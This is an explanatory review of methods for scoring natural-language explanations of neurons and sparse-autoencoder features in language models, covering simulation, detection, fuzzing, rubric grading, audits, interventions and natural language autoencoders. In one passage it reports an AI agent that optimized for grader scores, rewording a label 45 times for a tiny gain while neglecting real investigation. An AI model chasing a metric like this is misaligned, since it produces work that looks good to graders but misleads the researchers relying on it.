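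One experiment optimized directions in a layer to raise their explanation scores. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. The directions are easier for GPT-4 to describe, but they were optimized for that, so their scores are not evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them.

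OpenAI also acknowledged that the labels describe what makes a neuron fire but not what effects it has. A neuron that fires on periods might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The same label would score equally well in both cases, so simulation tests the prediction claim described earlier but not the use claim.

### Weak activations and output tokens

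Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, with Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator. They changed the examples it received in both roles because they wanted labels to hold for weaker activations as well. Features fire so rarely that a test on top-activating and random examples would mainly measure whether Claude 2 could tell large activations from zero.

Claude wrote each label from 49 examples. Ten came from the feature's strongest activations, 24 came from weaker intervals, and five were random. In the other ten, the tokens that usually make the feature fire appeared in different contexts. For a feature that fires on "the" in machine-learning text, these examples would show "the" in other kinds of writing, so a label like "the word 'the'" should prove too broad. In a new conversation, Claude used the label to predict activations on 60 unseen examples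 of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Twenty of the 60 examples showed the feature's usual tokens out of context. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, which compares only their order.

This mixture contains far more firing than ordinary text. The team also tried the principled correction, which is to weight each example by how common it is. Almost all the weight then fell on random examples, where features almost never fire, and many features' scores dropped close to zero. With this weighting, a label can do well if it leads Claude to predict zero almost everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms lowers its score a lot. The weighted score shows how a label would do on ordinary text, but the unweighted score is more informative about whether the label describes the firing.

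The simulator was supposed to receive a short label, but it received Claude's entire chain of reasoning when Claude left out the marks around its answer. This happened for 13% of features and 19% of neurons, though the scores didn't differ significantly as a result.

For the second test, which concerned output, the team gave Claude the same label and 100 tokens, and asked which ones might plausibly come next after the feature fired. Half the tokens were random and half were ones that the feature makes more likely, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. This is some evidence for the use claim. But the explainer had received the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, and the test used the next 50, so a label could score well partly by describing those ten.

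### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute when a dictionary has millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also argue that it measures the wrong thing. A typical feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so they think a good label should above all distinguish the contexts where the feature fires from those where it doesn't. They replaced predicted activation values with yes-or-no answers about whether the feature fires.

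In detection, the grader reads a label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the grader decides whether they are the right ones. The two scores can differ in a useful way. For the feature that fires on "the" in machine-learning text, the label "the word 'the'" would score well in fuzzing because it picks out the right tokens, but badly in detection because nearly every excerpt contains "the".

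The researchers also tried two cheaper scores and compared all of them with human ratings of 81 labels. The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, except for the embedding score, which needs only a small model:

| Score | What the grader does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
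| Detection | Decides whether an excerpt makes the feature fire | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the right tokens have marks | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Checks whether the label makes the excerpt's text easier to predict | not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and the excerpt are in meaning | about $50 | 0.32 |

On this evidence, detection and fuzzing take less compute and agree with human judgments just as well. Surprisal and embedding scores agree with those judgments much less, though Paulo and colleagues suggest using embeddings for a quick first sorting.

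A yes-or-no score still depends on the mix of excerpts. If ten of fourteen excerpts are silent, a grader that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this problem by averaging two rates:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{silent})\big)$$

The grader that always answers "no" now gets 50%. But the hypothetical weekday component from earlier had 35% specificity and 40% sensitivity. A perfect grader looking for weekdays would accept 35% of its firing excerpts. If 2% of the silent excerpts mention a weekday, the grader would reject 98% of them. The label would score 66.5%, even though it fits only about a third of what makes the component fire. The low sensitivity barely affects the score, because few silent excerpts in a random sample mention a weekday. Harder silent excerpts would reveal the low sensitivity,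 and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of these excerpts needs more work.

SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing autoencoders published by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues in 2025, made detection scoring standard. According to Chen, the grader receives unmarked excerpts of 21 tokens. SAEBench reports the grader's accuracy as the autoencoder's interpretability score, alongside results on other tasks.

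Because grading took little compute, Paulo and colleagues could also compare ways of writing labels. They scored labels for more than 500 features, each on 100 excerpts where the feature was silent and 100 where it fired, with ten of the latter from each decile of activation strength. Labels written from top-activating examples were short and good at ruling out silent text, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels didn't score much higher than those of Llama 3.1 70B. Both were about as good as labels written by a person, so by these measures, the gap between model and human labels that OpenAI found in 2023 had closed.

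EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, considers simulation scoring biased toward labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" could still score well if the evaluation texts contain few other uses of "stop".

All of these scores depend on what makes a feature fire. Paulo and colleagues added an intervention score, which measures how much easier it is to guess a feature's label from the model's text when researchers amplify the feature. One feature had no simple pattern in its inputs, but amplifying it made the model write words about reputation. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score may remove some that are easy to describe by their effects.

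### Grading by rubric

A grader can also give an opinion instead of a prediction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic showed pieces of text on which a feature fired to Claude 3 Opus and asked it to grade how well each one matched the label, using a short rubric. Paulo and colleagues gave their human raters a similar four-step scale, from a label unrelated to the text up to one that describes which tokens the feature fires on.

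Rubrics are easy to write and can cover qualities that a correlation can't, such as clarity. But a grader that sees only text on which the component fires has no reason to reject a label as vague as "words in context". Recent prompts are designed to rule out such labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used Qwen3-30B to filter published labels after inspecting some by hand and finding many unreliable. Their prompt tells the grader to judge each example separately, then rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples are and how specific the label is. Labels like "sentence endings" can get at most 2 for specificity unless the marked tokens share something more concrete that the label names. A label that lists unrelated things also scores low, so "weekdays, prices and football results" would fail even if it matched every example. A label was used as training data only if it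 scored at least 4 on both ratings and matched at least seven-eighths of the examples.

Other researchers ask for precision in the prompt used to generate the label. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the explainer must state what its hypothesis excludes. When it describes a feature's effects, it must find the narrowest description that covers the tokens the feature promotes and excludes those it suppresses.

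A model told to be specific can still get the specifics wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a stricter check, in which a model writes new texts that fit the label and researchers see whether the feature fires on them. This measures sensitivity, which ordinary detection mostly misses. The public database Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't make the feature fire at all, though texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature's label, "third-person singular verbs", also failed, because the feature actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

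### Who writes and who grades in 2026

Studies from 2026 differ in how far they separate writing an explanation from grading it. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating examples and returns a description and a score in a single answer. This method is close to how Jermyn scored features by hand, so a good score supports the pattern claim but is weak evidence about new inputs. The researchers also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human annotators. The 100 features came from a pool already filtered for activation strength and number of contexts.

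*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) separates the steps more carefully. The researchers fix each label before the grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sees the four firing and four silent excerpts used to test the label, so the label can't change to suit the test. They also hide from the grader which autoencoder the feature came from, so it can't favor the new method by name.

The choice of grader affects the scores. On the same labels, Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B, and smaller graders gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Within a study, the ranking of methods seems to depend less on the grader. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini used labels to predict whether each feature would fire on each of 15 unseen samples. When the researchers repeated the grading with GPT-5, the two sets of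 scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the method.

Some studies use two models so that the result doesn't depend on one model's biases. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how clearly each feature's activations shared a theme, on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told which kind of autoencoder had produced the feature. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, which is high enough to compare groups of features, but the two models would often rate a single feature differently.

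*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tested whether a change in training made the most important features easier to explain. Qwen2.5-32B wrote labels for the features and Mistral-Small-24B graded them, then the two models swapped roles. The score is the chance that the grader ranks an excerpt where the feature fires above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For one language model, Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.732 when Qwen wrote the labels, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when Mistral did. Swapping roles alone moved the starting score by 0.12, so a single score from one pair of models would mean little. The score improved in both arrangements, so the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of one writer or one grader.

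A grader might also favor descriptions written by models from its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested this on small networks that carry out known programs, so there is a correct description of what each component does. Models from four families experimented on the networks and wrote descriptions, which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 compared with the correct ones. Only the lower of the two grades counted, so neither grader could raise a score alone. The researchers found no consistent favoritism. GPT-5.4 gave its own component descriptions an average of 0.48 out of 1, while Gemini gave them 0.58. When grading whether a model had worked out the network's overall task, each grader gave its own family slightly higher grades, but the ranking stayed the same.

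The lower model grades agreed well with the lower of two human grades. For descriptions, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 between models and people and 0.80 between the two people. Agreement was much worse on whether a proposed experiment would properly test a hypothesis, at 0.48 between models and people and 0.46 between the people themselves, so the models had no shared human standard to match.

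### Is the procedure circular?

Calling a decomposition "human-understandable" is a claim about people, but in automated interpretability one model writes the label and a model, often the same one, grades it. A high score then shows that a language model could use a label written by a language model. The explainer and grader may share associations that people lack, or a bias toward the same smooth phrases. Bricken and colleagues considered automated interpretability a strong contender for recognizing good features, but wrote that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying".

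A label can't pass a prediction test through fluent wording alone. The test checks the grader's predictions against the actual activations of the network under study, not against the grader's own judgment, so an elegant but wrong label will lead to wrong predictions.

Chen tested this reply by shuffling the labels among features. The shuffled labels are just as fluent as the real ones, so any difference in score must come from their content. Scores with the real labels were modest, but much higher than with the shuffled ones. On ordinary web text, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 across 49 features with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. With GPT-4's old labels for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, Jev scored 0.197, and 0.017 after shuffling.

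The reply works only if a good score requires using the label. Chen also found that in one public set of fuzzing tests, a rule that made no use of the label could beat the language models, because the position of the marks revealed the answer. There was no clear sign that the models had used this. The reply also does not defend a rubric grade like the one in *ScopeSAE*, where the same model writes the description and grades it.

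Another defense is to test the method on components whose right description is already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method developed by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, who tested it on artificial components they had built to respond to a given phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". The developers had therefore set the right description themselves, rather than leaving it to a model. SASC recovered it 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when they added heavy noise or restricted the available text. But each of these components was designed to have one simple meaning, and components in real networks may not be so simple.

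A language model's success in using a label doesn't show that a human would understand it. For example, the *SAEVerbalizer* prompt gives "Dart constructor colon before super()" as a good label. A language model or a Dart programmer can use it to make accurate predictions, but most people can't.

The straightforward remedy is to give people the grader's task. Medical experts did this for 30 features in Bouchacourt and Brison's study, and *C²R* used human annotators to check GPT-5-mini. The model's answers matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate looks better than the correlation, probably because most samples were easy. If a feature is clearly inactive on nearly all of them, any two graders will agree nearly all the time, and the few samples on which it fires will show whether people and models read the label the same way.

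## Do highly graded explanations predict what a component does?

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, by GPT-4's assessment, a label accounts for most of what makes a neuron fire at its strongest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels that scored this high predict when the neurons fire, and whether the network uses the neurons for what the labels describe.

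### An audit of OpenAI's best labels

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with labels scoring at least 0.8, somewhat more than OpenAI had first reported, and picked 300 at random. They interpreted each label as a prediction that the neuron fires on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence using each one. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fits the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and left out the invalid and ambiguous ones.

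On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, and 50% of the passages that made them fire fit the label. In the terms used so far, sensitivity was 0.64 and specificity was 0.50. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as the predictor. Precision is then the share of predicted firings that really happen, and recall is the share of real firings that the label predicts. They combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either figure is low:

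$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.50}{0.64 + 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

The labels do contain information, since the average F1 was 0.00 when the researchers paired them with random neurons. But these were the best 0.6% of OpenAI's labels, and they still didn't fit half of what made the neurons fire.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original score. The sample included only labels with original scores between 0.8 and 1, so the original score may still separate good labels from terrible ones. But within that range, a label with a score of 0.95 is apparently no more reliable than one with 0.82.

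The audit counts any activation above zero as firing, although GPT-4 wrote its labels from each neuron's strongest activations. This makes the specificity test harsh, because weak and possibly meaningless activations count against the label. In the sensitivity test, however, the neurons failed to fire on more than a third of the fitting phrases, even though a faint response would have counted as a success.

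Some of the errors suggest what the labels missed. A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and the weekdays it misses are ones that don't follow "on". Another neuron's label describes small or minor changes, but the neuron responds about as strongly to big ones. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels whose neurons also fire on text outside the label, and found at least six where the neuron fires on the opposite of what the label describes. More often, the extra text formed a coherent concept unrelated to the label.

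They also trained a weighted sum of the activations from a group of similarly labeled neurons to predict whether a text fits the label. With 16 such neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. With 16 random neurons from the same layer, it was 0.69, so choosing neurons by label helped very little at that group size.

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI scores each neuron's explanation on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The label still correctly predicts how the neuron responds to the five top-activating texts, because they all contain "2000". The error shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001".

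Suppose that a share $p$ of all texts contains "2001". One random text lacks it with probability $1-p$, and five independent texts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The chance of catching the error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the label has a 99.5% chance of going undetected. It would take 693 random texts to have an even chance of finding a "2001". The same calculation applies when a label is too narrow because the neuron also fires on a second, rare concept, but too weakly for that concept to appear among the top five texts.

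Newer scoring methods fix only part of this problem. Sampling from all levels of activation helps with labels that are too narrow. But a test with 100 random excerpts on which the neuron is silent has only about a 10% chance of including "2001", and one wrong answer would lower balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by generating test cases from the label, so about half the cases for this neuron would contain "2001".

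### Where newer labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne did a similar check on SAE features. They studied Delphi, the software library that EleutherAI released for writing labels and scoring them by detection and fuzzing. They took the first 50 features of an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write labels through Delphi, and judged the labels themselves. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, have clear limits, survive attempts to break it, fit in one or two short sentences, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed:

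| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that leaves out a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | No mention that the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Too hard to read | 3 | 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements" |

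The 38% figure combines three kinds of problem. Nine labels were wrong or imprecise about when the feature fires, seven missed what the feature is used for, and three were accurate but impractical. Because the sample was only 50 features, the true rate for this autoencoder could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The judges were also the same two researchers who had set the criteria.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then tried to do better. They built an agent, a language model with tools for testing a hypothesis on new text, amplifying the feature and revising the label. They also had human interpretability experts write labels, with access to similar tools on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded all the labels, and these were the average scores on 27 features:

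| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts' label scored highest for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better, and that the grader gave them lower scores because they were more careful. For another feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If the feature also fires on those phrases, a good grader should do at least as well with the longer label. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might have handled the extra conditions better. But nobody outside the project checked that the experts' labels were right, so some of the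 low scores may be deserved.

The feature that anticipates words related to applications is a clearer case. The expert's description of this effect scored 55% on detection, close to guessing, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A correct account of what a feature is used for can therefore fail a detection test.

The agent optimized for these scores and rarely used its steering tool, because what it found by steering didn't raise them. On one feature it reworded a label 45 times in a row for a 2% gain, without investigating any further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept whichever label scored highest did better than both Delphi and the agent.

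### When the scores disagree

Using several scores makes it harder to optimize for a quirk of one of them. When Paulo and colleagues computed different scores for the same 800 labels, the scores were generally correlated but sometimes disagreed. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps experts interpret such disagreements by displaying labels from three language models, three scores for each label and a sample of the text on which the feature fires. For instance, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that a label describes the right kind of text but the wrong tokens.

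Three experts used the program to sort the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. They classed 45% to 51% as well explained and another 43% to 46% as noisy, meaning that the text that activates the feature has no coherent pattern. If they are right, better labels wouldn't fix most of the failures, because those features have no pattern to describe.

However, each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's categories with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The average F1 across categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier, so the percentages for the whole autoencoder are very uncertain.

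The reference set also shows that features with no pattern can pass automatic scoring. A rule that used the program's default thresholds, without human judgment, classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. The experts, with the classifier's help, identified 67% to 87%. But the rule was lenient, since a label needed an average score of only 0.35 to pass, while guessing gives 0.5. A stricter threshold would presumably catch more of the noisy features but also reject some good labels.

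Tests that grade features one at a time cannot detect one kind of failure. An expert found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked accurate by itself, and only comparing the two features showed that the first has an arbitrary exception. That exception matters to anyone who wants to use the feature to find every word starting with "sta".

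### Components that need several labels

Many neurons in the 2023 audit also fired on a second concept that their label didn't cover. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues address this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) by giving each component five labels. They collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the component's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. One neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic responded to several concepts, including quantities and indefinite articles.

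To test a label, they have a language model write ten texts that fit it and compare the component's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the component more strongly than a random one, so 0.5 is the level of guessing. The single labels in the comparison come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from a newer method for the other models:

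| Components | Single label | Five labels, average | Five labels, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

For neurons, the best of the five labels scores much higher than a single label, but the average one does not. Some of the improvement comes from choosing the best label after scoring all five. With only ten texts per label, the score of a label unrelated to the neuron would vary by about 0.09 around 0.5, and the best of five such labels would average about 0.61. That is too low to explain the 0.85 on GPT-2 XL, so the method probably finds concepts that OpenAI's labels missed.

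SAE features gain nothing from the extra labels. This would make sense if they have fewer separate meanings than neurons do, and the five labels for a Gemma Scope feature did tend to resemble one another. But the scores are so close to chance that they also give little reason to think the labels are good. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the published formula gives no credit when a feature is inactive on both texts, and a sparse feature is inactive on most texts.

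A component of an image model can be hard to label even if it has only one meaning, because different properties often appear together in images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found two features of one such model that fire on nearly the same pictures and in the same places. One represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

Gu and colleagues measured how much different kinds of explanation help a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, pick which of two similar images activates a feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only a written label, the judge was right 59% to 63% of the time on datasets of birds and cars, and 71% to 74% on the more varied images of ImageNet. Examples of strongly and weakly activating images raised its accuracy on birds and cars to between 68% and 73%. The researchers then added pictures made by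 turning the feature up or down inside the image model and converting the result back into an image. These raised accuracy on birds and cars by another one or two percentage points but made little difference on ImageNet. Although the pictures come from interventions, the experiment still tests whether an explanation predicts when a feature fires.

### Swapping activations between inputs

To test the use claim, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which transfers a neuron's activation from one run of the network to another. They ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and recorded the neuron's activation, then ran it on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the original. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses in its answer, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the answer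 in this task, even if it fires on every year.

They designed two tasks for each of six concepts, such as numbers, places and verbs. One task, for example, was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly without interference, and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped neurons in groups. They chose the neurons in three ways: by how highly OpenAI's method scored them for the concept, by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, and at random.

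Neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones on every task except numbers, where they did better than random neurons but much worse than neurons chosen by activation. The labels would not, for example, have helped someone choose which neurons to edit to change GPT-2 XL's answers about capitals.

Swapping all the neurons in a layer had strong effects, especially in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to produce the expected answer. A neuron could contribute to an answer that it can't change alone, so a failed swap is only weak evidence against that neuron's label.

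Selecting neurons only by when they fire still found neurons that the model uses. So the labels may have failed mainly because they predicted firing poorly, as the first half of the audit had shown. The gap between when a neuron fires and what the model uses it for may have mattered less. However, the comparison favors the activations, because the researchers measured them on the test prompts themselves.

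### Removing and amplifying a component

OpenAI's study also tested labels by intervening on the network, a method called ablation scoring. While GPT-2 XL ran, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with those GPT-4 had predicted from the label, and measured how much the output changed. They compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. The test gives more weight to prediction errors that affect the output than to harmless ones. But it still measures how well the label predicts activations, so a label can score well without describing the neuron's effect on the output.

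The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues introduced does test a description of the effect, $z$. It compares the probability that a language model gives to $z$ after reading text written with the feature amplified, $i$, and after reading ordinary text, $g$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid g)]$$

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 8% after the amplified text, its log probability rises by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's predictions. Otherwise a feature could score highly just by being amplified until the model repeated one word. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a randomly initialized one, and higher than real features with randomly assigned labels, so the score depends on both the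 feature and its description.

The best-known evidence that one label can correctly describe both when a feature fires and how the model uses it is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it in Claude 3 Sonnet with an autoencoder of about 34 million features. The texts that activate it most strongly are essentially all references to the bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a specific effect would be unlikely if the label were wrong.

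This example has limits. Templeton and colleagues chose the feature because it was easy to interpret, and don't present it as typical. They tested its specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations, and found that weaker ones also occur for other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. They found sensitivity harder to measure, so it is less clear how many mentions of the bridge the feature misses. Ten times the maximum is also far outside the model's normal operating range, so the experiment shows what Claude does when the feature is extremely active, but not how much the feature contributes when someone mentions the bridge in passing.

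### Are readable features useful for steering?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is easy to label and effective for steering. Across whole autoencoders, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between these two qualities. This means that in a random pair of their 90 autoencoders, the one with the better label scores is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

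The correlation depended on how sparse the autoencoder was. It was 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token and −0.22 when about 520 were. With only 15 autoencoders at each level, the negative value could easily be due to chance.

Steering was also not very effective in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so text that scored 0 on any of the three got 0 overall. Average scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17. They rose to between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers kept only features whose amplification strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. An autoencoder's label scores did not predict how much it would gain from this selection. Measuring features' effects is therefore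 a better way to choose features for steering than looking for the best labels.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason why observing activations isn't enough to determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two components always have the same activation, but the network's output depends only on the second. Any label that fits one fits the other, and both predict the output equally well, but only a change to the second affects the output. Running the network on more ordinary text can't distinguish them, because they always fire together. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention pushes the network's internal state in a direction that the observed data never cover, those data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

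Some experiments test the statistics that researchers use to find features related to a behavior, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability of the right answer, rather than written labels. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that one such statistic ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterward as an illustration, but the overall results are similar. Across four models, predictions based on how a feature's activation varies with the output got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of removals that had any effect.

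That is worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. These predictions used only activations at the last token of the prompt, and many of the features fire only on earlier tokens. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, got the direction right 91% to 97% of the time.

When Guo and colleagues amplified features up to about their normal maximum, gradients predicted the effects well. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. So a feature's effect under extreme amplification may be quite different from its effect at ordinary strength, which is another reason for caution about the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

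### Do single effects add up?

Even a correct account of each feature's effect might not explain a behavior that depends on several features at once, because later layers could make them reinforce or cancel one another. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this without using labels. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one point in a language model, removed hundreds of different combinations of them, and measured how the model's behavior changed. They then fitted a model that assumes the effects simply add up:

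$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features they kept, $g(S)$ is the resulting behavior, such as the network's preference for the correct verb form, and $\theta_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. They fitted this formula to 256 combinations of features and tested it on 128 others.

Across 18 pairings of a language model with a behavior, the additive model's predicted rankings of the combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual rankings. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. The researchers also replaced the 16 directions with random rotations of them that span the same space. The additive model fit the rotated directions less well in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2% of the variation unexplained with SAE features and about 12% with the rotated directions. This is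 evidence for the autoencoder's choice of units that doesn't depend on anyone finding the features understandable.

However, the additive model estimates each $\theta_i$ from many combinations at once, so a researcher who measures each feature's effect alone, with all the others in place, might predict less accurately. The additive model also did much worse when Ma and colleagues steered a language model with combined features on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. The additive model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.587 with the real ones, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.779. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and labels that describe the features one by one leave out all of those interactions.

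## Can an explanation be judged by rebuilding the network's state from it?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an internal state as a whole: the full list of numbers that a language model holds for one token after a given layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently published a very similar method two months earlier.

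A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a network's state in text without splitting it into components, so there are no components to label. It also replaces the judge with a second network, which tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. The text counts as good if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation this way. The reasoning is that nobody knows what a state really encodes, so nobody can check the text directly.

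### From a state to a text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the state takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads these passages and outputs a list of numbers. If $h$ is the state, rescaled to length 1, and $z$ is the text, training makes the average squared error small:

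$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the state that the reconstructor produces from the text. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average state, $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

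Neither formula requires readable English. In some of the team's early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The team now begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably rely on to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the states, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the states from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

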